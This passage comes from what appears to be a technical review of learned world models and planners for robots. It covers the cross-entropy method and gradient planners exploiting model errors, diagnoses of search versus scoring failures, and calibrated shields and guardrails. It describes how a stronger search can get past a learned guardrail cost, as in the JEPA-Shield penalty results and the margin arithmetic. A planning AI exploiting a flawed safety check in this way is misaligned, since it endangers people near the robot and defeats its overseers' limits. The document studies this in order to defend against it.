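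The check raised CEM's success rate on Wall after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Stopping CEM at its best iteration instead would have given a success rate of only 0.56. On Cube, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79. Success rose most for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 0.56 to 0.94. The check added at most about 3% to planning time on Wall and Cube.

Replanning makes the check much less important on Wall. The released procedure for that task stops each search after ten iterations, just before CEM's plans get worse. After a second plan, the success rate was 0.88 without the check and 0.89 with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81. The replanned results on Wall alone give no reason to suspect that a longer search does harm.

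The check can also reduce performance where the planner already works well. Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on Push-T and from 1.00 to 0.92 for DINO-WM on PointMaze. Even on Wall, the check did not stop overoptimization completely. Doubling the number of iterations reduced success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65. One possible reason is that the planner now minimises the mismatch too, so a longer search can also find plans for which the small network is wrong. If so, Bengio and colleagues' concern about giving a planner access to a checker's verdicts would apply here.

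### Searches that were too small

Longer search can also help a great deal. Zhang and Li compared a CEM search of 320 plans with the usual search of 9,000, for JEPA-WM and for a version of DINO-WM that Terver and colleagues trained. They ran 144 episodes per task, executing one plan in each without replanning.

| Task | Model | 320 plans | 9,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 12.5% | 67.4% |
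| Push-T | DINO-WM | 16.7% | 61.8% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 27.1% | 73.6% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 16.0% | 64.6% |
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 61.8% | 77.1% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 56.9% | 75.0% |

The larger search did better in every row, although its final ranking of candidates was no better than chance. Zhang and Li executed all 300 candidates from the last round of each large search. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 66.7% of episodes, the same rate as a candidate chosen at random. After the small search, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 18.1% of episodes, compared with 1.8% for a random one.

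These results are consistent because the large search had already made its useful improvements before the final round. In all but 14 of the 144 Push-T episodes, its last candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so choosing among them could make little difference. Earlier rounds had moved the whole group of candidates towards the goal, which was possible only because the predicted cost was informative while the plans still differed greatly. The model's predictions can therefore still be useful for planning, even though a random final ranking shows that further selection within that last group is useless.

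Comparing two budgets cannot show whether success peaks between them. For JEPA-WM on Push-T, Zhang and Li also tested a search of 1,920 plans, which succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, so success rose with each increase in budget. For Wall, they report only the original two budgets. The 64.6% for DINO-WM is much higher than the 39% that Tian and colleagues measured after the same number of plans, but the two teams used different trained versions of the model and slightly different planner settings.

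A better search method can have a similar effect to a longer search. The standard CEM samples the five actions in each block independently, so large movements in different directions tend to cancel. Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per block and repeated it five times, which let the planner explore larger overall movements. With the same three models, task costs and budgets, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the failures (38% at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty) were therefore avoidable without improving the model. Yin and colleagues count a failure as avoidable whether the model overrated a plan or the planner never tried a good one, so the 55% does not measure how often a longer search would have helped.

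### Does the extra search pay off when the agent replans?

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agents do replan, as a deployed robot would. For 16 combinations of model and task, the team used one set of episodes to choose a reduced search budget and a separate set of 100 episodes to compare it with the full search. The reduced budgets averaged 30% of the full ones. Success was higher with the reduced budget in eight combinations, the same in four and lower in four.

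With 100 episodes each, most of the differences are small enough to be chance, but one on Reacher is not. A model called INTACT solved all 100 episodes with a single round of 300 plans, but only 85 with the full 9,000 plans. LeWorldModel needed 80% of its full budget on the same task. INTACT includes a network that proposes actions directly, and CEM starts its search from these proposals. The later rounds may have moved the plans away from good proposals. However, Li and colleagues compared success rates rather than predicted and true costs, so the result doesn't establish that the planner exploited errors in the model.

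In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) tested how the length of search in a single planning decision affects success. The planner was a small network that improves a plan step by step, using the slope of the predicted cost. Chen tested eight Push-T scenes with each of two versions of LeWorldModel, for a total of 16 cases. Every run of a case replayed the same first ten commands. The planner then used 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next decision and 8 for every later one. The agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 cases respectively.

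Because the runs were identical up to that decision, the extra updates must have caused the changes in outcome. In one affected case, four updates gave a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the agent succeeded. Twelve updates lowered the predicted cost to 10.3, and the agent failed. Both changes occurred in the same scene, and the outcome in each of the other seven was the same at all three settings. The experiment shows that extra planning can turn a success into a failure, but with only one affected scene out of eight, it gives almost no information about how often this happens. Chen also notes that the cause could be the model, the way the cost measures distance, or the decisions that followed.

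### Training the model to resist the search

Planners that use gradient descent on the cost are especially likely to exploit the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues had found that CEM outperformed gradient descent on the same model, but it remained unclear whether model errors were the cause. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted and true costs on 50 PointMaze problems. The gap between the two grew throughout the optimisation with gradient descent, but there was almost no gap with CEM. The CEM result agrees with the 0% adversarial rate that Tian and colleagues later measured for CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze.

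Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM. Online world modelling runs the gradient planner, executes its plans in the simulator and adds the real outcomes to the training data. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It changes each recorded embedding and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and then trains the model to predict the correct next embedding anyway:

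$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\bigl\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr] .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the predictor, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are changes to the embedding and the action that must stay below a set size. The table gives success rates with replanning.

| Planner and model | Push-T | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, original model | 76% | 80% | 68% |
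| Gradient descent, online world modelling | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Gradient descent, adversarial world modelling | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| CEM, original model | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Adversarial training let gradient descent match or outperform CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the planning time. It also narrowed the gap between predicted and true cost.

Online world modelling resembles the cycle of testing and repair that LeCun proposes, so its weak result bears on his dispute with Byrnes. The team trained the model on the real outcomes of the planner's own plans, but success did not change on two of the three tasks, and the gap on PointMaze did not shrink. Byrnes would expect this, since the planner can exploit other errors after each repair. On Wall, however, Tian and colleagues removed most of the adversarial plans by correcting the labels. Fixing the cause of an error may work much better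 than only adding examples of it, though two experiments with different planners are weak evidence for a general rule.

Adversarial training may make guardrails less reliable. It teaches the model that slightly different actions lead to the same next state, which makes the predicted cost smoother and easier to search. But a guardrail may depend on such a small difference, for example when one centimetre separates a near miss from a collision. Task success would not reveal this loss of precision, so a team that uses the method should measure the model's errors near the guardrail's limit before and after training.

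### When more search helps and when it harms

Search helps as long as the plans being compared differ more in true cost than in the model's error. They usually do at the start, when most random plans are bad and even a rough prediction can identify the better ones. As CEM narrows its samples, the differences in true cost shrink and the model's errors account for more of the ranking.

Tian and colleagues measured this change on Wall by executing 50 candidates from one iteration at a time. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. If the formula for the real share of an advantage applied exactly, the variance of the errors would have grown from about 0.2 to about 1.3 times the variance in true cost. With the round-trip check, the share at iteration 20 was still 80%.

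The turning point depends on the model, the task and the planner, so no single search budget is safe for every combination. CEM with the original DINO-WM passed this point on Wall after 3,300 plans, but lost no solutions on PointMaze or Push-T in its full search. Jia and colleagues found that quadrupling the search lowered the true cost only where the planner had been missing good plans, and the reduction was clear only for DINO-WM. A team could use a separate set of problems to choose the number of iterations, as Tian and colleagues did for comparison. This raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.56 but did not improve it on TwoRoom. The team would also have to repeat the process after any change to the model or the planner.

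The largest single search in the studies by Tian, Zhang and Chen scored 27,000 plans, but testing the critics' prediction about powerful planners would take millions. All the failures in these studies were missed goals, and a plan can miss its goal without endangering anyone. Once the planner also minimises a guardrail cost, the search can exploit errors in the guardrail too, so the team has to repeat the test and plot guardrail violations against the amount of search.

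## Finding which part of the system caused a bad plan

A robot arm may knock over a glass even though a safe path existed. If the planner never tried the safe path, a longer search would probably make the arm safer. But the planner may have scored the path through the glass as better, and then a longer search could cause more collisions. A team that counts only violations can't tell these cases apart, so it doesn't know whether to lengthen the search or limit it.

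### Search failures and scoring failures

Jia and colleagues separate the two cases with a known solution, such as the recorded actions of a demonstration. Let $\hat C$ be the predicted cost, $a^*$ the known solution and $A$ the set of plans that CEM scored. A failed task is a search failure if

$$\hat C(a^*) < \min_{a\in A}\hat C(a) .$$

The known-solution probe compares the cost of a known solution with the costs of the plans that CEM scored. If the known solution has the lowest cost, it would have ranked first had CEM tried it. Otherwise the task is a scoring failure, because at least one plan that CEM scored had an equal or lower cost. The probe takes one extra evaluation of the cost function.

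Jia and colleagues combined the probe with two other measurements. CEM with DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 Push-T tasks. The team executed 900 of the candidate plans for each task and found one that worked in only three of the 20 failed tasks, so even a perfect rule for choosing among these candidates would have rescued at most three. The probe showed that in the other 17 tasks, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates. In one task, its predicted cost was 0.091, compared with 0.33 for the best candidate. The other measurement compares each plan's predicted cost with its true cost, which helps to explain scoring failures.

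Most failures on the 96 official Push-T episodes were also search failures (29 of 34 for DINO-WM and 23 of 28 for JEPA-WM). On Wall, where the known solution was a scripted path through the door, search failures made up 19 of DINO-WM's 25 failures.

The Wall result can be true even though Tian and colleagues found that extra CEM iterations made DINO-WM's plans worse on the same task. A search failure means that a better plan had a lower predicted cost than the chosen one, but the model may still have predicted the chosen plan incorrectly. Tian and colleagues also found that more samples per iteration raised success on Wall, as one would expect if CEM was missing good plans. A search failure is therefore a reason to search more widely, but running the same search for longer may not help.

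### When the cost works and the prediction does not

The results on Metaworld were the opposite. Jia and colleagues cut 112 short tasks out of demonstrations in which a simulated arm reaches, pushes or opens something. CEM failed 67 of these tasks with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, and none of the failures were search failures.

With DINO-WM, the median predicted cost was 0.32 for CEM's lowest-cost candidate and 0.58 for the known solution. When the team executed the plans, the true cost was 0.63 for CEM's candidate and 0 for the known solution. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, but the door stopped half open.

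To find out whether the cost or the prediction caused the bad plans, the team measured how well the cost separates successful plans from failed ones. They used the standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed plan has a higher cost than a randomly chosen successful one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The cost had an AUROC of 0.94 when computed on the images that the simulator actually reached, but only 0.54 when computed on the model's predictions of the same outcomes. The encoder and the cost formula were the same both times, so the difference comes from the predictor.

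A guardrail cost could have the same weakness. It might detect nearly every collision in recorded images and still miss the collisions in the plans that the planner selects. A high score on recorded images is therefore not enough to approve a guardrail.

Jia and colleagues also ran the comparison without search. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they executed all of the same 30 action sequences from demonstrations. At least one sequence worked in 159 tasks. With DINO-WM, choosing the sequence with the lowest true cost solved 134 tasks, while choosing the one with the lowest predicted cost solved 84. Averaging the 30 sequences without using the model solved 127. The average relied on knowing where the hand should end up, and most of its advantage over a CEM search started from demonstrations came from placing the hand correctly.

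### The same test on V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC showed the same pattern in the RoboCasa kitchen. It failed 10 of 90 short tasks, DINO-WM trained on the same real-robot data failed 15, and all 25 were scoring failures.

On separate development tasks, the team measured how often the cost ranked a successful demonstration sequence ahead of a failed one for the same task. For V-JEPA 2-AC, the rate was 0.97 when the cost was computed from real outcomes and 0.38 when it was computed from predictions. For DINO-WM, the rates were 0.89 and 0.55. The V-JEPA 2-AC rates come from only eight tasks, so they don't show that its predictions are worse than guessing, but the gap between them is large. V-JEPA 2-AC also predicted scene changes only about a third as large as the real ones, so a guardrail that relies on such predictions could underestimate how far a movement will push an object.

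Part of the problem comes from the unfamiliar simulator. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the predictor on a few demonstrations from RoboCasa and left the encoder frozen. V-JEPA 2-AC then solved 84 tasks instead of 80, and DINO-WM solved 82 instead of 75. Standing still solves 69 of these tasks, so the results are better evidence about reaching than about handling objects.

Changing the cost worked less well. A new cost, which compares the predicted change in the scene with the desired change, raised the ranking score on DINO-WM's saved sequences from 0.55 to 0.77. But when CEM minimised this cost, DINO-WM solved 74 tasks instead of 75, and V-JEPA 2-AC still solved 80. CEM had found other plans that scored better than the known solution but failed. Similarly, a repaired guardrail could do better on saved sequences without helping once the planner searches again.

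### Changing only the search or only the model

If the diagnosis is right, a larger search should lower the true cost where CEM misses good plans, and mostly lower the predicted cost where the model predicts plans' costs wrongly. Jia and colleagues tested this by comparing the usual CEM search with one that drew four times as many samples per iteration. They wrote down their predictions before computing any true costs for the larger search, although they already knew how many Push-T tasks it had solved. The last column of the table shows how closely changes in predicted cost matched changes in true cost across tasks, where 1 means both changes rank the tasks identically and 0 means no relationship.

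| Task | Model | Solved with usual search | Solved with fourfold search | Rank correlation of cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks for each model, without a matching improvement in the true cost. The difference between Push-T and Metaworld is statistically clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

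JEPA-WM solved 34 Metaworld tasks, up from 27, although the team had predicted a net gain of at most three. It solved 15 tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). In nine of the 15 new successes, the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit for success. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "scoring failure" as proof that more search cannot help.

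A smaller search didn't prevent the scoring failures either. When the team cut CEM from 4,500 plans to 450 on 28 development tasks, DINO-WM solved nine tasks instead of 13, and JEPA-WM solved eight instead of 11. Every failure was still a scoring failure, so 450 plans were enough to find one that looked better than the solution but failed. The critics' argument is about powerful planners, but a model with errors this large can also lead a weak planner to choose a bad plan, and capping the search budget would not prevent that.

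Push-T and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the team also kept Push-T fixed and degraded only the model. They rounded the predictor's weights to fewer bits, as engineers do to fit a model onto a smaller computer. The table shows the results of 96 new episodes at each precision.

| Model | Precision | Solved | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Full | 55 | 29 | 12 |
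| DINO-WM | 6 bits | 34 | 25 | 37 |
| DINO-WM | 5 bits | 24 | 19 | 53 |
| DINO-WM | 4 bits | 8 | 6 | 82 |
| JEPA-WM | Full | 57 | 35 | 4 |
| JEPA-WM | 6 bits | 59 | 32 | 5 |
| JEPA-WM | 5 bits | 52 | 35 | 9 |
| JEPA-WM | 4 bits | 33 | 22 | 41 |

The type of failure therefore depends on the model as well as the task. DINO-WM changed at 6 bits, while JEPA-WM hardly changed until 4 bits. If a team tests a guardrail at full precision and then compresses the model for the robot, extra search could do harm even though it helped in the tests.

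All the tasks in these experiments are short and simulated. The horizon seems to matter. When the team doubled the distance to the goal on 32 Push-T tasks, scoring failures rose to 13 of DINO-WM's 25 failures, although 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 were still search failures. The models are also not fully independent, since all except V-JEPA 2-AC use DINOv2 features, so DINO-WM and JEPA-WM could share a blind spot.

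### What other replacement experiments found

Yin and colleagues diagnose failures by replacing the planner while keeping the model, cost function and search budget the same. If another planner would avoid a failure, they count it as a search error. Their improved version of the cross-entropy method (CEM) avoided 74 of 135 failures, so they attribute at least 74 to the search. On the Wall task, DINO-WM failed 13 of 150 episodes. Replacing its predictor with that of a newer model, DDP-WM, removed two of these failures, while replacing the planner removed 11.

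The two teams use the word "search" differently. Yin and colleagues count a search error when CEM picks a plan that the model overrates and another planner avoids that plan. Under the known-solution probe, the same case may count as a scoring failure. The difference matters for safety because running CEM for longer could make such failures more common. A report on guardrail violations should therefore state which definition it uses.

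**Replacing the cost.** Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. CEM reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The predictor was still informative 75 steps ahead, and a linear probe could recover the agent's position from the embedding almost perfectly. But the distance between embeddings, which served as the planning cost, stopped growing at about 80 units of true distance and shrank beyond about 120. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving away, and in 26 of the 37 failures it ended farther from the goal than it started.

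Singh changed only the cost function. Measuring the distance between decoded positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. A small network that estimates the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. For points the same distance apart, the network's estimate was about 24% higher when the wall separated them, so the estimate reflected the detour through the door.

The same network did much worse with the original LeWorldModel weights, reaching 34% success, compared with 70% for decoded positions. An early version, trained only on embeddings of real images, had a 74% larger error on predicted embeddings. Adding predicted embeddings to the training data reduced this gap to 11%. A guardrail network trained on real images could have the same problem, and retraining it might be easier than improving the predictor. Singh tested only one environment, with one training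 run per model.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the environment's true dynamics and kept the encoder, cost function and search budget. The success rate rose from 66% to 77% on Cube but fell from 88% to 86% on TwoRoom. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on Cube and 86 of the 87 on TwoRoom, none of the recorded candidate plans reached the goal.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the search was the bottleneck. Their evidence shows that CEM had no good plan to choose from, but a misleading cost function could also have caused this by steering CEM's later rounds away from the goal. Scoring a known solution with the cost function would help to separate these explanations.

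*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a case study of a driving model, isolates the predictor's effect on information about obstacles. A probe for obstacles had an AUROC of 0.85 on states that the model had updated with camera images, but only 0.71 on states that it had predicted 15 steps ahead. The model is not a JEPA, and the study covers one training run, but the method would work for any fact that a guardrail needs.

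*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced both the predictor and the scoring method on 16 Metaworld tasks. It used the real simulator to predict outcomes and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, almost the same as the simulator.

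A better predictor could hardly have helped there, because the planner didn't look far enough ahead to identify good moves by distance. Alrasheed and colleagues also found that, with five-step plans, making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it ranked actions reliably. A team diagnosing a guardrail violation should therefore vary the planning horizon as well as the four main parts of the system.

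### A proposed procedure for guardrail violations

None of these studies diagnosed a guardrail violation. The procedure below is a proposed, untested extension of their methods. It replaces parts of the system with the simulator's ground truth and checks which replacement prevents the violation.

The team first reruns the unchanged system from the same start state with different random seeds, since CEM might avoid the violation by luck. If 60% of the reruns break the limit, a single clean run after replacing a part means little, but five clean runs in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

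It then computes the guardrail cost of the violating plan twice, on the model's prediction and on the encoded images of what really happened. If the cost is low on the prediction and high on the real images, the predictor is the most likely cause. If it is low on both, the encoder or the guardrail cost probably failed to detect the violation. If it is high on both, the planner chose the plan despite its high predicted guardrail cost, either because it found no safe plan or because the task cost outweighed the guardrail cost.

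The replacements test these suspicions.

| Part replaced | What the team does | Likely cause if the violation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Adds a known safe plan to the candidates and executes the cheapest one | The search missed a safe plan that the cost ranks first |
| Predictor | Runs every candidate in the simulator and encodes the resulting images | The model predicted the outcome wrongly, or the guardrail cost misread predicted embeddings |
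| Encoder | Keeps the simulator as predictor and gives a retrained guardrail network the exact positions | The embedding lacked a fact or held it in an unusable form |
| Guardrail cost | Keeps the simulator as predictor and rejects every plan that breaks the written rule at any physics step | The network, the weight or the spacing of the checks was at fault |

For the search test, the unchanged system must also execute its best-scoring candidate plan instead of CEM's usual average, because switching from the average to a single candidate could itself add or remove a violation.

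Replacing the encoder's output with exact positions also requires replacing the learned predictor with the simulator, because the predictor outputs only embeddings. The team should therefore compare this run with the one in which only the predictor was replaced. The same applies to replacing the guardrail cost. If that replacement fixes the plan, restoring the learned guardrail network but rejecting every plan it scores above a threshold would show whether the guardrail cost's weight was to blame.

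Running every candidate plan is practical in simple environments. Jia and colleagues completed about 240 Push-T runs per second. At that speed, running 9,000 plans would take 38 seconds, and running a million would take about 70 minutes. Rendering and encoding the images would take more time, and runs in a photorealistic kitchen would be far slower.

Some violations have more than one cause. Suppose the model predicts that a glass is one centimetre farther away than it is, and the guardrail network reacts one centimetre too late. If the arm hits the glass only when both errors occur, replacing either part will prevent the collision, but if each error is enough by itself, replacing one part won't. The team can resolve such cases by first using ground truth in place of every learned part, then putting the learned parts back one at a time.

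Each replacement also changes which plan the search selects. The new plan may avoid the glass but hit a hand, so the team should count all violations over many scenes, not just check whether the original violation disappeared.

The results would make the dispute between LeCun and his critics more specific. If adding a safe plan usually prevents the violation, better search should make the agent safer, as LeCun's position requires. The critics expect violations caused by wrong predictions or a flawed guardrail cost to become more common as the search budget grows. If the encoder causes most violations at every budget, the designers need a different encoder or another sensor.

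On a real robot, the team can run only part of this procedure. It can compare the guardrail cost on predicted and real images for the plan the robot executed, but it cannot have the arm carry out thousands of rejected plans to see which would hit someone.

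## Testing the guardrail itself while the planner searches against it

To test a guardrail, a team has to let the planner search for plans that pass it, then count how often an accepted plan breaks the guardrail's limit when executed. The result depends partly on how the guardrail enforces that limit.

### Penalties, constraints and shields

A **penalty** is the guardrail cost that LeCun proposes, which the planner can trade against progress on the task.

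A **hard constraint** rules out that trade. The planner discards every plan whose predicted states break the limit and picks the best-scoring of the rest. In the constrained version of CEM, only plans predicted to stay within the limit can shape the next round of samples. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) points out that this method treats the model's safety estimates as exact. The planner also needs a rule for when no sampled plan passes, and a common choice is to execute the plan that breaks the limit least.

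A **shield** checks the proposed plan and has a backup ready, such as braking to a stop. It accepts an action only if the robot could still carry out the backup safely afterwards. Otherwise, the robot carries out the backup that the shield checked one step earlier. If the robot starts with a safe backup and every check is correct, it will always have a safe backup. Mootz and colleagues used braking as the backup in their maze. In all 2,500 runs they checked, the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards.

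*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) argues that no finite penalty can stop a badly calibrated model from ranking an unsafe plan first. That is right, but a hard constraint has the same weakness if it relies on the same model. If the model predicts 5 cm of clearance where there is none, the plan passes. A shield is more reliable only if its check or its backup depends less on the learned predictions.

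A "constraint" can also be a limit on an average. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a planner can satisfy a limit on expected cost while allowing a few severe violations. A tester should find out whether a constraint applies to every episode or only to the average.

### How a larger search defeats a fixed margin

Suppose a guardrail estimates how far each plan keeps the arm from a forbidden zone, with a standard error of 10 cm. One plan would take the arm 20 cm into the zone. The guardrail accepts this plan only if its estimate is at least 20 cm too high, which happens 2.3% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve.

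Now suppose the planner proposes 192 such plans and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.023)^{192}\approx 0.99 .$$

The arm enters the zone only if the planner then picks a plan that the guardrail passed by mistake. The planner may well do so, because a shortcut through a forbidden zone often scores best.

Independent errors are the worst case. If all 192 plans shared the same error, they would all pass or all fail, and the chance would stay at 2.3%. Real plans fall somewhere between these two cases.

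A designer can add a safety margin by accepting only plans with an estimated clearance of at least 14.6 cm. If the errors are independent, this lowers the chance that any of the 192 plans passes to 5%. With the same margin, the chance rises to 40% for 1,920 plans and 99% for 19,200. Keeping it at 5% would require a margin of 25.5 cm for 19,200 plans and about 33 cm for a million. The required margin grows slowly, but the designer has to know the search budget in advance.

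### Conformal calibration

The example assumes that the designer knows the size and shape of the errors. Conformal calibration sets a margin without that knowledge.

A tester can compare the model's predicted position with the real one for each of 19 recorded movements that the model did not see in training. Suppose the largest error is 12 cm. If a twentieth movement comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new error exceeds 12 cm at most one time in 20. A plan with more than 12 cm of predicted clearance will then stay clear with at least 95% probability.

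In general, the designer chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the errors of $n$ recordings from smallest to largest, and uses the error at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 recordings and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 951st error. The argument uses only the order of the errors, so it works even for a poor model, which simply gets a wide margin.

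The same method can set a classifier's threshold, as in the maze experiment. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the acceptable miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30% to 67% with the planner's own embedding and from 16% to 28% with a separate safety encoder.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case must come from the same source as the calibration cases, so that their order carries no information. A planner can violate this condition because it selects its plan from many candidates, using the same model whose errors the margin is meant to cover. With a 5% miss rate, about 10 of 192 candidates will have an error larger than the margin, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often the planner picks one of them.

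This is a general problem in statistics. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the conformal coverage guarantee holds on average over all cases, and that coverage can be far lower among cases someone selects because they look interesting. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) shows this with predicted stays in intensive care. When an optimiser selected cases based on the predictions and a budget, ordinary conformal calibration was overconfident about them. Calibrating specifically for the selected cases restored the promised coverage.

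A robotics team could try something similar by running the planner in a simulator and calibrating on the plans it selects. But each new margin changes which plans pass, and so which ones the planner selects, so the team would have to repeat the calibration until the margin stopped changing. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that aggressive optimisation moves an agent away from the data on which its estimates are reliable, so the team would also need to recalibrate for each search budget. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left calibration on a planner's own actions to future work.

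### JEPA-Shield

JEPA-Shield, published in November 2026, combines a frozen LeWorldModel with a calibrated shield. Kim and colleagues tested it on VParkBench, their parking benchmark. Each planning decision has five steps.

1. The planner samples candidate plans, and the world model predicts the embeddings that would follow from each. A small network converts them into the vehicle's positions and angles over the next 4.8 or 6.4 seconds.
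2. A second network marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image.
3. The shield surrounds each predicted position with a calibrated margin. Together, these regions form a tube around the predicted path.
4. For each candidate, the shield keeps as much of the plan as it can while still leaving room to brake safely, with the whole tube inside the limits. It replaces the rest with braking.
5. The planner averages the shielded candidates, giving cheaper ones more weight, and samples again around the result. After six or seven rounds, the shield checks the final average.

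The last check is necessary because an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes a parked car on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may lead straight into the car.

To calibrate the tube, the team used 1,000 held-out trajectories and a miss rate of 5%. Each trajectory gets one score, its largest scaled error:

$$R=\max_{h,d}\frac{\lvert x_{h,d}-\hat x_{h,d}\rvert}{\sigma_{h,d}} .$$

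Here $x_{h,d}$ is the real value of coordinate $d$ at step $h$, $\hat x_{h,d}$ is the predicted value, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error for that coordinate and step in the training data. The score uses the largest error along the whole trajectory, so the resulting margin covers all steps at once.

The team also tested a learned safety penalty, which is the closest published test of LeCun's guardrail cost. A network used the predicted embeddings to estimate the vehicle's smallest clearance, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with a negative estimate. The vehicle still broke a limit in 87 of 288 episodes. The rate was 36.5% with the car, 41.7% with the tractor-trailer and 12.5% with the car in the photorealistic lot. In one episode, the tractor-trailer jackknifed after 5.7 seconds. With the full shield, it parked in the same scenario in 25.4 seconds by reversing and then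 driving forward.

The result supports the critics, because the planner repeatedly chose plans that broke the limits despite a large penalty. But it doesn't show that search caused the violations, because Kim and colleagues used a single penalty weight and did not vary the search budget. They name errors in the world model and the clearance network as possible causes, but did not measure them separately. They also did not put the penalty through the cycle of testing and repair that LeCun's case depends on.

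**The shield and its ablations.** The full shield had no violations in 288 trials, though the true rate could still be about 1%. Two other versions were tested to find out which parts mattered, one with no shield and one with the shield but no calibrated margin. The table shows the share of episodes in which the vehicle parked without breaking a limit.

| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car, photorealistic lot |
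|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety penalty | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without the margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

Without the shield, the tractor-trailer broke a limit in 34.4% of episodes, almost as often as with the penalty. A planner that predicts physical positions parks better, but it needs the shield to stay safe. Without the margin, violations returned in the first two settings. The margin matters most for the trailer, because a small error in the predicted angle between tractor and trailer can put the predicted position of the trailer's rear far off.

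The full shield also parked most often, even though one might expect a more cautious system to get stuck more. Part of the reason is that an episode with a violation cannot count as a success.

Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a plan from their shield respects the limits with at least 95% probability. They state that this coverage is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner". Applying it to the chosen plan requires also assuming that the plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Those trajectories came from recorded expert and controller actions, whereas the planner chooses its plan by searching over 1,344 candidates for the car, 3,840 for the tractor-trailer and 960 in the photorealistic lot.

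The proof has other limits. It covers only the moments between action blocks. These are 0.2 seconds apart, and the vehicle can travel up to 30 cm from one to the next. The proof also assumes that the map of unsafe areas is cautious enough, because the calibration covers only errors in predicted motion, and that the vehicle executes the whole plan without replanning.

The vehicle executes only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan and then checks again, so prediction errors near the end of a plan rarely cause harm. This probably explains much of why it did better than the 95% guarantee. A vehicle can also leave its predicted tube without hitting anything.

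The lack of violations is good evidence in favor of guardrails. The planner used the shield's verdicts throughout its search, with up to 3,840 candidates per decision, and Bengio and colleagues expect loopholes to appear in this situation. But the task suits a shield unusually well. The team had labels for the vehicle's physical position and for unsafe areas, the limits were simple shapes seen from above, and a stopped vehicle was safe because nothing else moved. Stopping would not be safe for a robot arm that has begun to tip a pan of boiling water over someone's hand.

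The experiment also required simpler predictions from the world model than most guardrails would. The model predicted only how the vehicle would move, while the map of obstacles came from the current image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about limits that depend on how the robot's actions affect other objects or people.

### Pixels to Proofs

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach called SLS². It uses a hard constraint with calibrated margins and works entirely in the embedding, so the planner never needs the robot's physical state. The name refers to system level synthesis, a control method that designs a plan together with a rule for correcting the robot when it drifts off course.

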